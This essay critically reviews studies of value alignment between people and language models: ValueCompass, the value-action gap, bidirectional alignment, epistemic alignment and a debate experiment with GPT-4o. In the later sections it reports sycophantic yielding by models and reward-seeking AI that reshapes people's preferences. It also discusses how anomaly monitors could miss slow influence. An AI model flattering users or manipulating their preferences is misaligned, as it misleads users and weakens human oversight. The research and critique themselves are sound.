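Health myths can be checked against medical evidence, but values have no such reference, so researchers usually ask people and models the same questions. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) took this approach, with Mitra as one of two senior authors. Its lead author, Hua Shen, also led the main paper on the bidirectional framework. The team used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 56 values, including equality, honesty, wealth and social power.

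They recruited 112 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Germany, France, Canada and Australia. Each person read about an AI assistant in one of four settings (healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public-sector funding) and rated how far it should align with each value. Five models also rated the values, and the team averaged each model's answers to eight wordings of the question. A later version of the paper tested GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

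To compare the models' ratings with people's, Shen and colleagues reduced each average rating to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average across countries, at 0.529, and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, at 0.405. Every model scored lowest for India. National security was one of the clearest disagreements, since people often endorsed it and the models' ratings were largely "disagree".

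The 112 respondents were spread over seven countries and four settings, so each combination had only four people, far too few to represent a country's values. On a scale from −2 to +2, one person switching from one extreme to the other would move that group's average by one point.

It is also unclear how closely the questions for people and models matched. People rated whether an AI assistant should align with a value. In the sample prompt in the paper's appendix, the model has to suppose it comes from the United States and rate how strongly it agrees with the value. Someone might value wealth personally and still see no reason for a medical chatbot to do so. If the team used this wording throughout, part of the gap between people and models may come from the difference in questions.

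### What the F1 score measures

An F1 of 0.529 is easy to misread as agreement on about half of the values. The score depends on which answer counts as positive, and Shen's team chose "disagree". In that case

F1 = 2 × (values both sides reject) ÷ (values people reject + values the model rejects)

The F1 formula does not count values that both sides accept. Suppose people reject 6 of the 56 values, a model rejects 12, and 4 of these are the same. F1 is 2 × 4 ÷ (6 + 12), or 0.44. But both sides also accept 42 of the same values, so they agree on 46 of 56, or 82%. If "agree" were the positive answer, the same ratings would give an F1 of 0.89.

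Simple agreement can be high even when a model reflects none of people's objections. A model that accepted every value would match these people on 50 of the 56, more than the model in the example does, but its F1 would be zero. Shen's team chose F1 because most answers were "agree". Cohen's kappa, an alternative that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.35 in the example. F1 is a reasonable measure of whether a model rejects the same values as people do, but a poor measure of how much they agree overall.

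### Stated values and chosen actions

Psychologists use the term "value-action gap" for people who, for example, say they care about the environment but do not recycle. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests language models for a similar gap by comparing two sets of answers from the same model.

They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of Schwartz's 56 values, they generated two actions, described briefly in the first person, one expressing the value and one going against it. This gave 7,392 pairs, or 14,784 actions. Each model first rated the value in the scenario and then, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. The team again averaged the results over eight wordings.

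The table shows how often the two answers conflicted. "Disagree" is again the positive class for the F1 scores. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they are averages of the published country scores.

| Model | F1 | Mismatched pairs | Accepted the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 14.25% | 626 | 427 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.43 | 14.69% | 802 | 284 |
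| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 14.96% | 903 | 203 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 15.48% | 415 | 729 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 16.13% | 497 | 695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 0.51 | 16.26% | 789 | 413 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 19.22% | 36 | 1,385 |

GPT-4o-mini had the best F1, at 0.564, with 15.48% of its pairs mismatched. Three models had fewer mismatches but lower F1 scores. GPT-4o-mini scored higher because it more often rejected the same value in both tasks, roughly 740 times by a calculation from the published figures, compared with about 420 for Llama. GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 was less than a third of GPT-4o-mini's, but its mismatch rate was less than four percentage points higher. Nearly all its mismatches were in the same direction, which suggests that it tended to choose the action that expressed the value, whatever the value was.

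Shen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between "agree" and "disagree" answers and note that random answers would score about 0.3, but they still describe the misalignment as substantial. The mismatch rates suggest a more moderate conclusion, that the stated values differ somewhat from the choices but still carry information about them. If GPT-4o-mini's two sets of answers had been unrelated, about 29% of the pairs would have conflicted, and the actual rate was roughly half that.

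Some of the mismatches may arise because the actions don't clearly express the intended stance. People from the relevant countries checked a sample of 90 actions and judged that 88% did. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines. The researchers treated this as endorsing dominance, though it could equally describe an ordinary manager. In another example, they counted publicly criticizing members of one's own religious group as rejecting loyalty, which many loyal members would dispute.

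The evidence of harm is even weaker. One researcher reviewed 7,106 mismatches and found potential risks in 480, about 7%, most of which concerned discrimination.

These choices were all hypothetical. The prompts asked each model to imagine being from a particular country, so it gave both its values and its actions in a role. The researchers acknowledge that a forced choice between two options simplifies real decisions, and that they did not test longer conversations. A test of conduct would have to give a model a task, such as running a team's schedule, and record whether it consulted the people affected.

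## Alignment as adaptation on both sides, 2024 to 2026

Hua Shen, who led the group's studies of values, has built a framework called bidirectional human-AI alignment around the idea that people change as they use AI. Someone who writes with an AI assistant every day may come to write differently, and may want something else from the assistant a year later. Researchers who compare a model's values with people's usually treat the people's answers as fixed and look for faults in the model.

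Shen, then at the University of Michigan, set out the framework with 23 co-authors in a literature review, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). The next year, 21 of the 24 published a position paper based on it, *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Mitra is not an author of the framework, but she has helped to organise events about it and has written several studies with Shen.

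### The framework and its two directions

Shen's team started with 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly on machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. They kept 411, which 13 researchers sorted by topic. The team's main criticism is that alignment research usually treats its task as static and one-way, determining what people want and then making the AI match it. This approach misses the effects of long-term use. In one study they cite, AI assistance changed how people wrote and how they thought about writing, which changed what they needed from the next generation of assistants.

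The framework joins two processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customise AI. "Aligning humans to AI" means studying how people adapt their thinking and behaviour, and supporting them in "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to AI advancements". Each process has two research questions.

| Direction | Question | Examples of topics |
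|---|---|---|
| AI to humans | Which values matter, and how do people specify them? | Ratings, written principles, conversation |
| AI to humans | How can developers build those values into AI? | Training data, customisation, evaluation |
| Humans to AI | How do people learn to perceive, explain and criticise AI? | AI literacy, explanations, audits, well-founded trust |
| Humans to AI | How do people and societies change their behaviour? | Teamwork with AI, effects on jobs and schools, regulation |

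Much of what "aligning humans to AI" covers is making AI fit people, though the phrase sounds as if people must fit themselves to AI. Regulation forces companies to change their AI, and audits give people grounds to object to it. The YouTube and Amazon audits would belong here. The position paper changed the wording to aligning humans "with" AI, which is a little better.

The complaint about one-way research is only partly right. Shen and colleagues found many studies on how people make sense of AI and work with it, though researchers in that field often don't call their subject alignment. They found less work on AI literacy, audits for ethical values, effects on society, and working with AI that is at least as capable as its users. The framework helps connect two research communities that use different vocabularies, but it doesn't provide a way to measure whether people have adapted well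 or badly.

### Workshops at ICLR and CHI

In April 2025, Mitra was one of 15 organisers of a workshop at ICLR, another machine learning conference. The organisers' description, *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), emphasised training methods that let AI systems keep adapting as people's values and circumstances change. She also co-wrote a 2025 paper with 10 others, under the same main title, for a discussion session at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction.

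*Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-hour workshop at CHI 2026 in Barcelona, with Mitra again among 11 organisers. It reports that the ICLR workshop received more than 100 submissions and that over 100 people filled the room at the earlier CHI workshop. For 2026, the organisers planned to have participants draft short position papers during the session and discuss how to measure bidirectional alignment. They also planned to follow up with an open repository and joint publications.

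### How people want a chatbot to handle knowledge

People often ask a chatbot to cite good sources, admit uncertainty or give several points of view, but they can only type the request, and the chatbot may not comply. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), including Mitra, use the term "epistemic alignment problem" for the mismatch between how a person wants knowledge delivered and how the system delivers it ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). They present the problem as an example of bidirectional alignment.

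They describe a user's wishes as a profile with three parts:

E = ⟨r, p, t⟩

Here r is a number from 0 to 1. A user near 0 wants to avoid false statements, even if the answer leaves things out, while a user near 1 wants full coverage and accepts some errors. The second part, p, ranks possible answers by preference, and t lists the aids the user wants for judging an answer, such as citations. The system has a profile of the same form, and the problem arises when the distance between the two profiles passes a threshold. The notation organises the problem, but the distance can't be calculated because Clark and colleagues give no formula for it.

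They derived ten challenges from philosophical work on knowledge. One is deciding when a chatbot should decline to answer, since declining too rarely may do harm and declining too often makes it useless. Another is that some answers depend on the setting. For example, eating with the left hand is acceptable in many places but impolite in India. A third is checking citations, since a source may not exist, may not support the claim or may itself be unreliable. They cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even random citations raised people's trust in an answer.

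To find out whether users run into these challenges, the team collected 128 examples of custom instructions (standing requests to a chatbot) from Reddit. GPT-4o labelled them and two experts checked the labels. About 92% of the examples addressed at least one of the ten challenges. One user invented a scale for answer length, and another wrote in capital letters that the chatbot must not use American units. Nobody used the word "sycophancy", but many told the chatbot to challenge them.

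Clark and colleagues call this strong validation of their framework, which overstates the evidence. People who share custom instructions are likely to be unusually dissatisfied with a chatbot's normal behaviour. The labels also covered only the ten challenges already on the list, so the labelling could not have revealed any others.

They then examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had published and built by early 2025. OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave touched on all ten challenges. Anthropic's documents covered sycophancy and unnecessary refusals but had less on hedging and the range of viewpoints. Neither company offered dedicated settings for citation standards, uncertainty or balance, or a way for users to check whether the chatbot had followed their preferences.

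Clark's team proposed adding such settings and marking each answer to show how the settings had shaped it. They also suggested that the system learn a user's habits and recommend adjustments. They recognised the risk that a chatbot catering to its user's preferences can end up telling the user what they want to hear.

### A debate between people and GPT-4o

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tested how far each side gives way in an argument. Mitra and Shen were among the authors. They recruited 266 adults in the United States and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should make community service compulsory. People rated how far they agreed and explained why. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

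- reading a fixed statement against their view, with the option of searching the web
- debating a standard chatbot
- debating a personalised chatbot, which knew such things as their age, occupation, broader views and first answer

Both chatbots were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the person. The debates lasted at least ten minutes, and each person had to send at least five messages. Afterwards, people rated the topic again, and the researchers had GPT-4o give its own rating based on the conversation. The researchers converted all ratings from a nine-point scale to a five-point one.

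| | Fixed statement | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 83 | 84 | 82 |
| Average change in people's ratings | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average change in the model's rating | 0 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Gap between person and model, before | – | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| Gap between person and model, after | – | 1.71 | 1.65 |

The three groups total 249 people, but the paper reports a sample of 259 after exclusions. The zero in the first column was guaranteed, because a fixed statement cannot change its position.

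Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted while the model's changed substantially. The table supports the claim about the model, but the claim about people goes too far. The two chatbot groups did not change significantly more than the group that read a statement, but the readers changed by 0.75 points on average, and every group was given an argument. The readers may have found the statement persuasive, or people may simply give slightly different ratings when asked twice. The averages also count a move away from the chatbot's position the same as a move towards it. The experiment therefore suggests that a debate changed people's ratings about as much as reading a statement did.

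The published averages show that people also moved. In the standard debates, the gap shrank by 1.75 points. The model moved 1.19 points, so people must have closed at least 0.56 points of the gap, or nearly a third. In 44 of the 84 standard debates, the gap shrank mainly because the model moved, and in 22 mainly because the person did. In 13, it did not shrink.

Jiang's team also report that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides, but the evidence for this is weak. The personalised model moved 0.29 points more than the standard one, but the standard error of that difference, roughly calculated from the published figures, is about 0.17, so it could easily be chance. For people the difference was only 0.06. Six people swapped sides with the chatbot in personalised debates, compared with one in the standard debates. But the person moved more than the chatbot in 20 personalised debates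 and 23 standard ones.

The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to label changes of position from one message to the next. The chatbot shifted after 40% of personal stories, 40% of emotional appeals and 41% of logical arguments, although the researchers wrote in their summary that personal stories were the most likely trigger. Some of these shifts may have been politeness. When one participant called the sale of location data "dystopian", the chatbot replied that it could feel intrusive, and GPT-4.1 labelled this as a move towards the participant.

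### Sycophancy or a fair concession

Jiang and colleagues call the model's movement over-alignment and connect it with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of the merits. They suggest that the model gives in too easily to strongly held opinions. If they are right, the shrinking gap reflects a fault in the AI.

The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. GPT-4o was arguing an assigned position, not a view of its own, and may have gradually stopped playing the role. The average starting gap was close to the maximum of 4, so the model began near one end of the scale and had little room to move except towards the person. On average it ended up nearer the middle without changing sides, as it might have if it had slipped back into giving balanced answers. The researchers could have tested this by having GPT-4o argue its assigned side with someone who raised no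 objections.

The chatbot may also have yielded because some of the arguments were good. One participant explained that compulsory service at school had led to a love of volunteering, and the chatbot accepted that a requirement can have this effect, as a reasonable person might. To identify sycophancy, researchers would have to vary the quality of the arguments and test whether the model yields as readily to bad ones.

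On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the standard chatbot's sycophancy at 4.6 and the personalised one's at 4.4, both just below the midpoint. Jiang's team stress that people underestimated how much the gap had closed, but allowing for the different scales, people noticed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the change.

Other experiments show that AI can influence people much more. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people and found that a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. A chatbot that covertly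 argued against people's views whenever the policy came up shifted opinion by only one point in eight weeks.

These results make it hard to treat the steadiness of Jiang's participants as a general rule. Jiang and colleagues also worry that small, unnoticed influences could build up over time. The covert chatbot results are evidence against a large effect of that kind, at least for one policy. But that chatbot argued against its users, whereas the team fears one that drifts towards its users' views and hardens them. An eight-week study of an agreeable chatbot would test that fear more directly.

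### When the AI changes the person

The gap between people and an AI can also close because the AI has changed the people. This is the more serious objection to bidirectional alignment, which makes human change part of the goal. ValueCompass, the group's comparison of people's and models' values, treated a wide gap as a sign of misalignment, but in the debate experiment a narrowing gap was a warning. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to judge whether alignment is going well.

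Shen took up the problem in a NeurIPS tutorial, *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), using work by Micah Carroll and colleagues. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll's team ask which preferences an AI should serve if its own actions can change them. They start from a standard model of decisions, in which an AI receives a reward for each action it takes in a given situation. Then they add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward depends on θ, which the AI's actions can change. An AI can therefore increase its reward by serving the person better or by making the person easier to please.

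Suppose a news app earns a point whenever a reader likes an article. The reader prefers long reports and likes six out of ten. If the app showed a month of angry short posts instead, the reader might develop a taste for them and like nine out of ten. The app would then be better by the reader's new preferences but worse by the old ones. Always using the old preferences wouldn't solve the problem, because that would count against a tutor who gave a bored student a love of mathematics.

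A company could exploit this ambiguity by saying that people had "adapted" to its product when they had merely stopped objecting. In the framework, however, adaptation includes criticism. Shen and colleagues want people to be able to spot risky AI behaviour and stop it, and the tutorial lists people as designers and overseers of AI as well as "subjects" vulnerable to manipulation. Under the heading "Safeguarding Co-adaptation", the review also calls for controls that let people halt or redirect an AI, and for better ways to check whether it is being honest. Other proposals are automatic monitors that learn an AI's normal behaviour and flag departures from it, and practice exercises for human supervisors. Some of these measures are meant for advanced systems that might seek power or deliberately mislead people.

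This reply makes clear that the framework does not endorse manipulation, but the safeguards are research proposals, and some would miss the problem. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour could overlook an influence that is slow and the same for everyone, because it would have learned to treat that influence as normal. Jiang and colleagues suggest warning users when a chatbot converges too quickly on their position, but the warning would also go off when a user had made a good point.

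The review's idea of recalibrating trust is easier to test. Researchers can give people a mix of correct and incorrect AI answers and record which they accept. If people accept more of the correct answers and fewer of the incorrect ones after months of using a system, they have adapted well, whether or not they agree with it more often. The test requires claims that researchers can check, so it is much harder to apply to values.
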